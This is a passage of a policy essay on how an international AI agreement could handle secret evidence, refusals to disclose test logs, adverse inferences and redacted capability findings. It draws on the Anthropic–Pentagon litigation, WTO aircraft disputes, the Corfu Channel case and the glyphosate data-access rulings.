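The government's main argument is that the armed forces cannot safely depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks that reserving this control creates uncertainty during operations. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*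 (2026) reports that, at a hearing in May, two appeal judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic could justify the designation.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not adequately address AI surveillance. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. In its view, the government was free to stop buying Claude but had instead punished the company for its public criticism.

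Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on almost all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also noted that the government had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models once the military had installed them. Anthropic's lack of such access was now undisputed. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was likely to appeal.

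On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result under the other statute. It held, by two votes to one, that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority looked at what Anthropic could do and did not require a hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for deliberate sabotage by deceptive means. CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, fears that ordinary contract restrictions could now get a supplier treated as a security risk.

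On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

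Congress may also limit this use of the designation. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a defence bill provision that would bar the government from using one of the two statutes to designate a domestic company for declining contract terms.

The claim about backdoor access is the part of the dispute most relevant to a capability finding. The US government described its own leading developer's technology in a way it could not support in the California case, where Anthropic was able to respond. If State X described Firm A's model to an international body, Firm A might have no right to correct the description.

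### When state control is justified

State X may still have good reasons to control some of Firm A's data. An elicitation method that makes a model better at AI research might also make it better at finding flaws in military software. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the weights could use them for cyberattacks. Governments restricted access to centrifuge designs for similar reasons.

Firm A also has weaker incentives to protect the public than to protect its profits. If its method leaks, it loses a commercial advantage, but it does not bear all the harm from the attacks that the method makes possible. It might accept the risk of a leak in return for access to State Y's market. State X may also have intelligence that Firm A lacks, for example that one of the proposed inspectors works for a foreign intelligence service.

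Under the agreement, State X would be responsible for Firm A's compliance, so it would need to know what the company tells inspectors. Otherwise it might have to defend evidence it had never seen.

These reasons justify controlling weights and some elicitation methods more than they justify controlling scores. A score may reveal something about State X's military potential, but it would not help a rival build a better model. By joining an agreement with a training trigger, State X accepts that the international body will learn whether Firm A's model has passed 60%. If State X could classify the result, it could choose whether the trigger applied to it.

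### Reviewing secrecy decisions

Independent review could stop State X from using security as an excuse. One model is the law behind the D.C. Circuit case, which gives a company 60 days to ask the court to review its exclusion (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its petition five days after receiving notice, but the court took another 200 days to rule.

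The designation remained in force during that time. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused to suspend it in April, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. National courts may therefore be too slow and too deferential to governments to review secrecy decisions in a dispute over training.

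An AI agreement could set up a small panel of experts whom both State X and the international body accept. They would read the disputed file on State X's premises and decide within two weeks whether disclosing it to inspectors would cause real security harm. They could also propose a substitute, such as a summary or a sealed test run. State X would almost certainly refuse to let the panel declassify anything, but it might let the panel tell the body whether the secrecy claim was justified.

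Before anyone runs the tests, State X should also have to list the types of information it considers secret. If the list included methods for finding software flaws, a later claim that such a method is secret would be more credible. The panel would have good reason to be suspicious if State X added AI research scores only after seeing the 66%. The list would need an exception for unexpected dangers, since nobody can predict everything a new model will do.

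### A direct channel for companies

Companies could also communicate directly with the international body. Nuclear operators in Europe already report their material to the European Commission under the Euratom treaty. With a similar channel, Firm A could correct technical mistakes in State X's account, comment on a draft finding and report that State X had forbidden it to provide evidence.

The channel would be of little use if Firm A could be prosecuted for using it. Members would have to change their laws so that a company could at least report that relevant evidence existed, without revealing its contents. China would need to approve such reports in advance under Article 36, and probably under the State Secrets Law too. Even then, a company that depended on government contracts or chips might stay silent.

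Firm A could also misuse the channel by falsely claiming that State X had banned it from sharing a file that the company itself wanted to hide. The body should therefore ask State X to confirm the ban in writing. If State X denied the ban, Firm A would have to hand over the file or explain why it could not.

### Separate commercial and security labels

The OPCW's classification levels combine harm to companies with harm to states, while the WTO's aircraft rules were designed for commercial secrets. An AI agreement could use separate labels for commercial and security secrets. The developer would control the commercial label and could waive it, while the state would control the security label and have to give a reason for using it.

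Suppose Firm A's evaluation report is 40 pages long and State X identifies six pages of prompts that could help someone attack computer networks. Those six pages would get a security label. The other 34 would get only a commercial label, so Firm A could show them to inspectors without State X's consent. If all confidential information had the same label, State X could withhold the whole report without explaining which kind of harm it feared.

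Separate labels would not settle the dispute if the six pages contained the elicitation method itself. Inspectors might still be able to run the method in sealed form on new tasks, unless State X showed that even this would reveal something dangerous. The security label should also expire after perhaps six months unless State X renews it with new reasons, because elicitation methods lose their value quickly. Model weights would need longer protection.

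## Adverse inferences from withheld evidence

State X might still refuse to release the six pages of prompts, and Firm A might refuse to open its own logs. Inspectors would then have to decide whether to ignore the missing evidence or draw an adverse inference against whoever withheld it. The WTO's appeal judges worked out the main rules for such inferences in 1999, in a dispute between Brazil and Canada over finance for regional jets.

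### Canada's refusal to disclose an aircraft deal

Brazil accused Canada of subsidising exports of regional aircraft, partly through the Export Development Corporation (EDC), a government agency that finances export sales. The EDC had agreed to finance 16.5-year leases of aircraft for ASA, an American airline group.

WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exports. The panel that first heard the case explained in its April report, the WTO's *Canada* (1999), that government finance is a subsidy only if its terms are better than the recipient could get on the market. Brazil therefore had to compare ASA's terms with commercial ones. But its evidence about the deal came from two public reports ASA made to investors, a quarterly filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and an annual report. The detailed terms the panel wanted to see were not public.

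Canada refused to give Brazil information about the EDC's financing during consultations, and later refused the panel's request for the terms of the ASA deal. The Appellate Body rejected both of Canada's justifications in its August report (WTO, *Canada*, 1999).

Canada argued that it did not have to answer until Brazil had made a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to win unless the other side rebuts it. The Appellate Body found no such condition in Article 13 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets panels seek information from anyone. A panel may need the information to judge whether the complainant's evidence is strong enough. A government that refused on this ground would be deciding whether its opponent had made a case, which is the panel's job.

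Canada also called the panel's confidentiality procedures inadequate, although it had proposed them itself. The procedures predated the two-tier rules of the Airbus and Boeing cases. The panel had made only one change to Canada's proposal, at Brazil's request, and Canada did not appeal against the decision to adopt the procedures. It also joined Brazil in asking the Appellate Body to use them during the appeal. The judges found this request "curious" because Canada considered the procedures unsafe.

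Article 13.1 states that a WTO member "should respond promptly and fully" to a panel's request. Canada denied that this created a legal duty. The Appellate Body held that it did. Without such a duty, it reasoned, the panel's right to seek information would mean nothing, a government could control which facts the panel saw, and members' right to have their disputes resolved would become "an illusion and a vanity". It also linked the duty to members' general obligation to take part in disputes in good faith.

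A WTO panel cannot search offices or seize files. In its dispute with Canada, Brazil argued that adverse inferences were therefore the only practical way to enforce the duty to answer a panel's requests for information. The Appellate Body agreed that panels may draw them, but not as a punishment. Panels routinely infer unknown facts from known ones, and a refusal to answer is itself a known fact. The inference depends on what Canada's refusal makes more likely, not on how badly Canada behaved.

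Brazil still lost the point. The panel had declined to draw the inference because Brazil had "made no attempt to demonstrate" that ASA's terms were better than the market's. The Appellate Body found the panel's explanation unclear and thought it might well have drawn the inference itself. But the panel chooses which inferences to draw, and the Appellate Body could overturn that choice only for a legal error or an abuse of discretion. It found neither, so the claim remained "not proven".

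On appeal Brazil tried to supply the missing comparison by arguing that 16.5 years exceeded the ten-year maximum in an international arrangement on export credits. Canada replied by citing four aircraft deals that ran for 15.25 to 18.25 years. The Appellate Body refused to consider Brazil's argument because Brazil had not put it to the panel and because ruling on it would have required new facts.

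Brazil won on two other Canadian programmes and remained free to bring a new case about the EDC. Even so, the result is unsatisfactory, because Canada breached a legal duty, failed to justify the breach, kept its information and still won on the EDC. The Appellate Body's main remedy was to advise future panels to warn a government during the case that refusing to answer may count against it.

### How much other tribunals have inferred

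The same thing happened a year later, in a European complaint about US restrictions on imports of wheat gluten. The United States withheld data that it considered commercially confidential. The panel proposed two procedures to protect the data, but the United States would show it only to the panel, which refused to communicate privately with one side. According to the WTO report on the appeal, the judges deplored the US conduct but upheld the panel's decision not to draw an adverse inference. The Europeans had relied mainly on the refusal itself, without explaining which other facts supported which conclusion.

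WTO panels seldom draw adverse inferences. *Rice Age*, a commentary on a dispute over Turkey's rice imports, notes that panels have threatened them more often than they have drawn them. The panel in the Turkish case did draw one, after the United States had made a prima facie case and Turkey had repeatedly refused to answer the panel's questions.

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has relied on indirect evidence. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and sailors died. The United Kingdom had no direct proof that Albania was responsible. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the court held that a state's control over its territory neither proves that it knew what happened there nor shifts the burden of proof. But because such control can prevent the victim from obtaining direct evidence, the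 victim may rely more freely on inferences, as long as they leave no room for reasonable doubt.

The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, and held it responsible by eleven votes to five. Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers five months earlier. After the British found the minefield, Albania neither protested about the mines nor investigated who had laid them. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours and brought the minelayers within about 500 metres of the coast. In a test on a moonless night, experts at an Albanian lookout post could see and hear a small blacked-out ship.

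The judges refused to find that Albania had conspired with Yugoslavia to lay the mines. The United Kingdom relied on a former Yugoslav naval officer, who claimed to have seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships, but the court wanted more certainty for a charge of "such exceptional gravity".

The United Kingdom withheld evidence in the same case. Albania claimed that the British ships had not been passing peacefully, and the court asked for their naval orders. The British government refused to produce them, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. The court drew no adverse conclusion. The British representative explained that the orders dealt only with what to do if someone fired from the coast. The ships' behaviour was consistent with this, since they did not attack even after hitting mines.

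This was lenient, but the judges had good evidence of what the ships had done. Inspectors could not check Firm A's account of its prompts in the same way, because nobody outside the company sees its test runs.

The United Kingdom lost on another issue. Three weeks after the explosions, it swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure the evidence before someone removed it. The court unanimously held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, and warned that only the most powerful states would be able to use a right to do this. By the same reasoning, State Y could not justify hacking into Firm A's servers by claiming that Firm A was hiding its test results. If states may not seize evidence, they have a greater need for a lawful way to draw conclusions when it is withheld.

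### Annex V and "facts available"

Annex V of the WTO's agreement on subsidies expressly addresses withheld evidence in cases about whether a subsidy has seriously harmed another member's interests. All members must help to develop the evidence. If a government does not, the complainant may present its case using the evidence it has, including the facts of the refusal. The panel may fill gaps with the best information otherwise available, and should draw adverse inferences from a failure to cooperate.

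Annex V also protects the party that receives the requests. Before drawing an inference, the panel must consider a neutral representative's advice on whether the requests were reasonable and how hard each side tried to answer them. If a party unreasonably withholds information that would help its own case, the panel should not ordinarily ask for it again, which discourages tactical delay.

Annex V did not apply to Brazil's claim, which concerned prohibited export subsidies, but the Appellate Body used it to support panels' power to draw inferences. It reasoned that members would hardly have given panels that power over subsidies that are only sometimes illegal while denying it for those that are always illegal.

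National authorities have a related power when they investigate foreign subsidies. Under Article 12.7 of the same agreement, they may rely on "facts available" if a company or government does not provide necessary information within a reasonable time, or significantly impedes the investigation. The aim is to replace the missing information as accurately as possible. For example, if a company will not disclose how much it exported, the authority might use customs records.

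The US Department of Commerce turned its power to draw adverse inferences into something close to an automatic penalty. In an investigation of supercalendered paper, a glossy paper used in magazines, it asked Canadian producers to report any other forms of government assistance. One producer, Resolute, reported none. Officials who later checked its accounts found entries that looked like assistance. They refused to accept any information about the nature or value of these entries and treated them as subsidies that justified import duties. They calculated the benefit using rates from an unrelated investigation, although the actual amounts were in Resolute's ledger.

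The WTO report on the 2020 appeal upheld the panel's ruling that this practice was illegal. The department had to establish that the missing information was necessary, and could not conclude "mechanically" that everything a company had failed to report was a subsidy. In other cases the department had applied the same practice to a tax deduction for the wages of disabled workers and a government bonus for employees. Article 12.7 requires decisions to be based on facts, so even a real failure to answer could not be the only basis for one.

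One of the three judges thought the Appellate Body should not have ruled on the practice, since the United States had already cancelled the duties on Canadian paper retroactively. WTO members adopted the ruling in March 2020, but the United States said it would not comply, according to the blog post *U.S. Says It Won't Comply in DS505 (Supercalendered Paper)*. The reasoning is still a useful warning for an AI body. A broad question such as "Do you have any other relevant tests?" would cover thousands of harmless files, and missing one of them would not show that a company's model was dangerous.

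### The odds that the model has reached the trigger

Suppose Firm A declares only its 54% score. Inspectors reach 57% with their own prompts and tools, and ask for the logs of Firm A's other tests. Firm A refuses. How much this should change the inspectors' minds depends on how likely Firm A would be to refuse in each case, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes the reasoning explicit:

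**Odds after refusal = odds before refusal × (chance of refusal if the model has reached the trigger ÷ chance of refusal if it has not)**

When protection for company secrets is poor, a developer's refusal to share data is only weak evidence that its model has reached the trigger, because many developers with nothing to hide will also refuse. Suppose the inspectors start with a 20% probability that the model has reached the trigger, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that a developer would refuse 90% of the time if its model had reached the trigger and 60% of the time if it had not. A refusal then multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises them to 0.375, a probability of about 27%.

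If the inspectors can protect data so well that a developer below the trigger would refuse only 10% of the time, dividing 90 by 10 gives 9, the odds rise to 2.25, and the probability that Firm A is above the trigger is about 69%. Firm A has behaved the same way in both cases, but concern about confidentiality, its best innocent explanation, is now a less plausible reason for refusing.

| Probability before refusal | After refusal with poor protection | After refusal with good protection |
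|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 70% | 78% | 95% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has data on how often AI developers would refuse such requests, and inspectors should not claim to know the rate precisely. The comparison still shows that sound confidentiality rules, usually seen as a concession to companies, also make a refusal more informative. A body that protected secrets badly would learn less from companies whether they cooperated or refused.

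The calculation is easy to misuse. If Firm A refuses three requests for the same logs, inspectors must not multiply the odds by nine three times, because all three refusals probably have the same cause. They should also remember that companies hide other kinds of bad news. Firm B might conceal a score of 45% because it would disappoint investors, and such motives make refusal more likely when a model is below the trigger.

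A refusal is also evidence of what the developer believes, and only indirectly of what the model can do. Firm A may withhold a 66% score that came from leaked answers, or it may honestly disclose everything without having found the prompts that would take its model past 60%. The safest inference is often about the contents of the file, for example that the missing logs contain a score above 60%. Inspectors would then need other grounds to think that the score was sound.

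### Conditions for an inference against Firm A

The trade cases and the formula together suggest what an AI body should establish before it counts a developer's refusal against it.

| Condition | Reason | Example for Firm A |
|---|---|---|
| A specific and necessary request | A vague request catches harmless omissions | Logs of all runs on the agreed tasks in the past three months |
| Adequate protection | Otherwise companies with nothing to hide will refuse too | Inspectors read the logs on site, on an offline computer |
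| Possession | A company cannot hand over what it does not have | Computing records show that the runs took place |
| A warning | The company may not realise what its refusal will cost | A letter states the deadline and the inference that will follow |
| Some independent evidence | Refusal alone cannot establish a capability | The inspectors' own method has reached 57% |

Firm A should be able to object to the confidentiality protection before it refuses to provide its data. The agreement could have developers help write the confidentiality rules in advance, which would make a later complaint about them as unconvincing as Canada's. A neutral official, like the representative in Annex V, could hear any remaining objections within a few days. Firm A's objection would be much stronger if a leak had occurred since the rules took effect.

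Possession of the evidence is the easiest condition to evade. The Appellate Body assumed that Canada's government had the information because the government never suggested otherwise. Firm A could reply that it had deleted its logs to save storage. The agreement should therefore require developers to keep test records for a fixed period. Deleting them after receiving the request would be at least as suspicious as refusing to hand them over. If Firm A had lost them in an ordinary technical failure, inspectors should draw no inference and should ask it to rerun the tests.

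The independent evidence has to make it plausible that the model has reached the trigger before anyone considers the refusal. It does not have to prove this, since proof would make the inference unnecessary. A score of 57% does this quite well, because a modest improvement in prompting could close the gap. A score of 20% would not, unless inspectors also found that Firm A had used far more computing time on testing than it had declared.

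Firm A might also refuse to let anyone read its prompts but offer a sealed run on new tasks at the neutral data centre instead. The refusal would then have a credible commercial explanation, and the result of the run would be better evidence than any inference from the refusal. Inspectors should accept the offer and treat the refusal as significant only if the run leaves an important question open, such as whether the method contained hidden answers.

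### When State X refuses

In Canada's case, the government was defending its own agency and its own decision to stay silent. Firm A, by contrast, is separate from State X and might be willing to disclose logs that State X's secrecy laws forbid it to share. The inspectors would have to consider what State X's refusal shows and who should bear the consequences.

State X's refusal may show very little. An official who applies a general ban without reading the file reveals nothing about its contents. If State X's laws block almost every request for test logs, it might refuse 90% of the time for a model that has reached the trigger and 85% of the time for one that has not. With the same starting probability of 20%, the refusal raises the probability that the model has reached the trigger to only about 21%.

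The refusal supports a stronger adverse inference if State X withholds logs selectively. Suppose it has released the logs of five models with low scores and blocks the release of only Firm A's. Inspectors could ask whether officials had read the logs, which rule they had applied and what they had released before, and State X should have to answer. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state cannot meet a request for an explanation merely by claiming ignorance, and may have to describe what it did to find out.

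Firm A's offer to cooperate counts in its favour only if the offer was genuine. A company that knows its government will block disclosure can safely offer everything. Firm A's offer would be more convincing if the firm had placed a sealed copy of the logs in joint custody before the dispute began, so that it could not later replace them.

The body should not fine Firm A or accuse it of concealment for obeying State X's law. But a training trigger depends on what a model can do, not on its developer's conduct. If State X's refusal and the other evidence together show that the model has reached 60%, training should stop even though Firm A is blameless. Otherwise State X could protect Firm A, its national champion, by refusing on the company's behalf. The agreement could require State X to compensate Firm A if the finding later proved wrong, which would discourage State X from refusing unnecessarily.

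The inference should not extend to State X's other developers, because State X's refusal to release Firm A's logs is not evidence about a model that another company trained. In the paper dispute, the panel also faulted the United States for using Resolute's rate, which rested mainly on adverse assumptions, to set the rate for two other Canadian companies.

### Whether silence can justify a halt

A halt might permanently end Firm A's lead over Firm B. If the probability that the model has reached the trigger is 69%, there is a 31% chance that the halt is a mistake. The judges in the Corfu Channel case would not have accepted that much doubt. Judge Zoričić thought that even the finding that Albania knew of the minelaying rested on conjecture. Nobody knew when the minelayers had worked or what the weather had been like, and he thought Albania's behaviour might reflect the inexperience of a new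 government. Inexperience could also make a young AI company with chaotic records look guilty.

The opposing argument is that the agreement will fail if withholding evidence has no consequences. Brazil complained that the panel in its case had given uncooperative governments a "simple and foolproof roadmap" for avoiding liability. An AI developer could avoid liability even more easily, because it holds nearly all the evidence and can continue training while inspectors argue about access. The companies with the most to hide would gain the most from refusing. If refusal counts against a company, developers below the trigger have a strong reason to disclose their evidence, and those that still refuse look more suspicious.

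Both arguments are right, but about different decisions. A lasting halt should require something close to the certainty the court demanded in 1949, and a developer's refusal to share evidence can help meet that standard only when the other evidence is already strong. In the table, a refusal under good confidentiality protection raises the probability to 95% only if it was already about 70%.

A short pause needs less certainty because a mistaken one does less damage. A simple rule would be to pause training when the expected harm from continuing exceeds the expected harm from stopping. If wrongly allowing training to continue is three times as harmful as wrongly pausing it, a pause is justified when the probability that training should be paused exceeds 25%. The threshold rises to 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful. State X and State Y would be unlikely to agree on how harmful each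 mistake is during a dispute about Firm A, so the agreement should set the standard of proof for each measure in advance.

The body could also report, without making a capability finding, that it was unable to verify that Firm A's model was below the trigger. Chemical inspectors may similarly record an uncertainty, and the IAEA may report that it cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material. The AI body's report would pause further training of the model until Firm A produced the logs or agreed to an adequate sealed test, so Firm A could not shorten the pause by staying silent.

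Rival states could abuse such a rule. State Y might press for files it knew State X could not release, hoping that a pause would gain Firm B a few months. So only the body's own inspectors should be able to make a request that can lead to a pause, and the neutral official should first confirm that they need the file.

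## Publishing a finding that rests on proprietary data

The body will have to explain its conclusion to people who may never see Firm A's logs, whether it finds that Firm A's model has reached the trigger or reports that it could not tell. Chemical inspectors publish nothing about a state without its consent, and the IAEA reports on dozens of states in one standard sentence. Neither approach would be enough to justify an order that stops a named company from training. WTO panels and scientific committees publish much fuller reasoning while leaving out the company data behind it.

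### What readers can follow in a redacted aircraft report

In 2018 the EU claimed that it had finally complied with the WTO rulings against launch aid for Airbus, and a new panel examined the claim. The panel's public report, *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft* (2019), replaces every piece of confidential information with the same three asterisks in brackets, whether it is a single figure or a whole phrase.

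One dispute in the report concerned a German loan for the A350 XWB. The German state bank KfW had changed the loan's terms, and the EU argued that the new terms matched those of the market, so the subsidy no longer existed. The panel deleted the interest rates, the sums and most of the dates, but a reader can still follow its argument:

1. Airbus had a right to repay the old loan early. The panel therefore asked whether a commercial lender would have preferred the new terms or would have taken the early repayment and invested it elsewhere.
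2. The EU had compared the new terms with the old ones. The panel held that this answered "the wrong question", because it assumed that Airbus would not have repaid early.
3. Consultants for the United States had made the right comparison and found that early repayment would have paid better. The panel doubted their calculation too, partly because it used some payments from the old, subsidised terms.
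4. The EU had to prove its claim and had not done so, so the panel rejected it.

A reader can check the logic of each of these steps without knowing any of the rates. The report states which of the consultants' two returns was higher but withholds both figures. Without them, a reader cannot repeat the calculation or judge how large the gap between the returns was.

Redaction works well here because the EU lost for leaving out a comparison, which the panel could explain in words. The finding on Firm A would depend much more directly on a number. The body could still state that the score was above 60% and explain why it rejected State X's objections, but readers would have to trust its arithmetic.

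The WTO's procedure also lets both sides check the text before publication. The panel sent them a draft on 17 October 2019 and the final report on 25 November. In the second round of the Boeing case, this stage also covered how to classify certain information. The WTO report marks BCI and HSBI differently, so readers can see how sensitive each missing passage is. A similar check would let Firm A catch a revealing detail, provided it could not use the check to reargue the whole case.

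### Two UN verdicts on glyphosate

The closest scientific precedent is the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), an expert group that advises the UN's food and health agencies on pesticides in food. *Pesticide residues in food 2015* (FAO/WHO, 2015) states that most of the JMPR's published evaluations rest on unpublished studies submitted for its use. It says national regulators should not approve a product on the basis of an evaluation unless the data's owner agrees or the regulators have properly obtained the data themselves, a restriction similar in effect to data exclusivity.

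The World Health Organization's (WHO) International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) relies on publicly available evidence. In March 2015 it classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC found sufficient evidence in animals and limited evidence in people, from studies linking glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. In May 2016 JMPR concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through diet, as WHO (2016) reports.

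The WHO denied that its two groups, IARC and JMPR, had contradicted each other. The Western Producer's *Glyphosate unlikely cancer causing, says UN expert* quotes the WHO calling their conclusions "different, yet complementary". IARC looks for hazards, meaning anything that can cause cancer under some conditions, while JMPR assesses risk, which also depends on how much of the substance people eat. A chemical can be a hazard at high doses and pose almost no risk in the traces left on food.

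This explanation is sound but incomplete. JMPR's conclusion was narrower than it may have seemed to the public. Harry van der Wulp, an official at the UN's food agency, stressed to the Guardian that it covered only diet and that the situation of people exposed at work was less clear (quoted in Agri-Pulse's *Glyphosate unlikely to pose cancer risk through diet, WHO says*).

### How much of the disagreement came from secret data

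In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. IARC had also assessed hazard and reached the opposite conclusion, so the distinction between hazard and risk cannot explain this second disagreement.

EFSA had studies of glyphosate that IARC could not see. *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019), the EU General Court's judgment in a lawsuit over those studies, records that both sides attributed the agencies' different conclusions to this unpublished evidence. EFSA's press release called the extra studies only "one of the reasons". EFSA also assessed glyphosate by itself, while IARC included studies of weedkillers that mix it with other chemicals.

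A task force set up to compare the evidence found that EFSA had cited six rodent cancer studies and 30 studies of genetic damage that neither IARC nor JMPR had evaluated. IARC had also cited five rodent studies and 49 studies of genetic damage that were missing from JMPR's last full assessment, in 2004. JMPR had access to company files but had not kept up with published research.

Data access therefore probably explains much of the split between IARC and EFSA, while the different questions explain more of the split between IARC and JMPR. Nobody can quantify either effect, because a clean test would require giving the same experts both sets of studies and asking them the same question, which neither comparison does.

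An AI body could easily end up in EFSA's position. Suppose a university tests Firm A's model after its release, using an ordinary setup, and publishes a score of 54% with all its prompts. The international body has found that the model scores above 60%, using a method it cannot show. Outsiders could check only the university's result, and many would believe it over the body's.

### What the dispute did to trust

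Keeping the glyphosate studies secret made EFSA easier to criticise. The Irish Farmers Journal's *Glyphosate studies must be published* notes that activists questioned the studies' credibility while outsiders could not openly assess them. Because critics could not examine the data, they turned to the experts' possible conflicts of interest. Greenpeace's *Industry ties raise questions about UN body assessing glyphosate cancer risk* (2016) objected to the industry ties of at least two JMPR experts. EFSA refused to release the names of the national experts involved in its assessment, or their declarations of conflicts of interest.

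The effect on decisions is easier to trace than the fall in public trust, which no figure measures. The EU's approval of glyphosate was due to expire at the end of 2015. The EU extended it twice and asked its chemicals agency for another opinion. That agency agreed with EFSA that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as carcinogenic, but the EU did not renew the approval until December 2017, for five years and with restrictions. The General Court attributed part of the delay to the disagreement with IARC.

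A training trigger could not work with a delay of two years.

### Tweedale and Hautala

On 7 March 2019 the EU General Court ruled on two requests for the glyphosate studies. Anthony Tweedale had asked for two studies on pregnant rabbits that EFSA used to set the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. Heidi Hautala and three other members of the European Parliament had asked for the studies behind EFSA's conclusion on cancer, and sued over the 12 they considered most crucial.

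The rabbit studies show how a public number can rest on private data. According to the EU General Court's *Tweedale v EFSA* (2019), the studies established that a daily dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight had no observed harmful effect. Assessors divided this by a safety factor of 100 to get an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, up from 0.3. Anyone could check that division, but only people with the full studies could check the 50-milligram figure.

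In both cases, EFSA eventually released the raw data and tables of findings but withheld the descriptions of materials and methods, and in Hautala's case also the discussion of the results. It argued that the withheld parts contained commercially valuable know-how and that the released data was enough to check its work. Firm A would probably propose a similar arrangement, publishing the scores but keeping the method secret.

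The court annulled both refusals. The EU's general rules on access to documents require an institution to protect commercial interests unless a stronger public interest favours disclosure. A separate regulation presumes that the public interest prevails when information "relates to emissions into the environment", so the institution does not weigh the two interests. The cases therefore depended on whether information from animal experiments in a laboratory met that description.

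The court reasoned that farmers release glyphosate into the environment on purpose, so its emissions are real. It took information about emissions to include their effects on health, and whatever the public needs to check whether the authorities assessed those effects correctly. The animals had received far higher doses than people do, but this made no difference because the purpose of the studies was to establish the danger to people. Since the presumption applied, EFSA's argument that it had already released enough was irrelevant.

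The court also recognised a limit, because the protection of business secrets would mean very little if every document with some link to emissions had to be public. EFSA said the ruling "provides orientation" for bodies that interpret these access rules (quoted in FeedNavigator's *EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies* (2019)).

Neither ruling would force an AI body to publish Firm A's method. An international body is not bound by EU access rules, and a test score is not information about emissions. Even the EU's AI Office could apply the ordinary balancing test, which also protects inspections and investigations. But the drafters of an AI agreement could adopt a similar presumption, so the court's reasoning is still worth answering on its merits.

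The best argument for disclosure is that results are hard to check without methods. A table of tumours does not show whether the experiment was well designed, and a list of solved tasks does not show whether the prompts contained the answers. But publishing a toxicity study does not make the chemical stronger, whereas Firm A's method makes models more capable. If the body published it, developers everywhere could use it to push their own models past 60%, which the agreement is meant to prevent. The manufacturers of glyphosate also kept some protection after disclosure where regulators need permission to rely on their data, but Firm B could use published prompts without going through a regulator.

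For these reasons, the body should publish a lot about how it tested the model but very little about the elicitation method, which independent reviewers could read on the public's behalf.

### A model finding for Firm A

The following draft assumes that inspectors ran Firm A's method in sealed form on new tasks, and that the model scored 64%.

| Item | Published text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Training must stop once a model can solve 60% of the agreed type of AI research task. |
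| Finding | Firm A's model has reached the trigger. |
| Test | Inspectors ran the model on new tasks at a neutral data centre, using prompts and tools that the agreement permits. They confirmed that it was the declared model and that the method contained no answers. |
| Result | Above 60%. |
| Uncertainty | The whole 95% margin of error is above 60%. Repeat runs agreed. |
| Scope | The finding concerns what the model can do with this help. It does not estimate how likely the model is to cause harm. Tests with simpler prompts may give lower scores. |
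| Who saw the data | Four inspectors from four countries saw the results, and two of them read the method. Their declarations of interest are public. |
| Withheld | The exact score, the method, the test dates and the computing power used, because they could reveal a trade secret. The tasks, because inspectors will use them again. |
| Objections | State X argued that some tasks were too easy. The inspectors removed these tasks and the result remained above 60%. |

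The line on scope is there because of the glyphosate case. A capability is closer to a hazard than to a risk, since the harm also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards it has. If a national regulator later judged Firm A's product safe to sell, that judgment and the finding could both be right, and the public would already have been told so. The warning about simpler prompts prepares readers for the university's result of 54%. Readers may also infer from it that Firm A has a good method, but a rival could learn that anyway by testing the released model.

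Saying only that the score is "above 60%" reveals less than giving a range. If the body published the full margin of error, from 61% to 67%, anyone could take the midpoint and recover the 64%. If it says that the whole margin is above 60%, a reader who knows that there were 1,000 tasks can work out that the score is at least about 63%. That small disclosure is worthwhile because it shows that the result was not borderline.

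A negative finding needs different wording. The body should state that inspectors "did not get the model to 60% with the methods they tried". A simple "no" would overstate the finding and would not distinguish a score of 59% from one of 20%. Other states have good reason to want to know how close the score was, so the body could tell them in confidence. It should be careful about announcing a date for the next test, because a retest in a month would suggest a close result and one in a year would not.

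The body could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full confidential report, so that a later review panel could check the report against it. The hashed file should include a long string of random characters. Without it, a rival could uncover a short statement such as "the score was 64%" by calculating the hash for every percentage from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched.

### What a score, a date or a computing budget reveals

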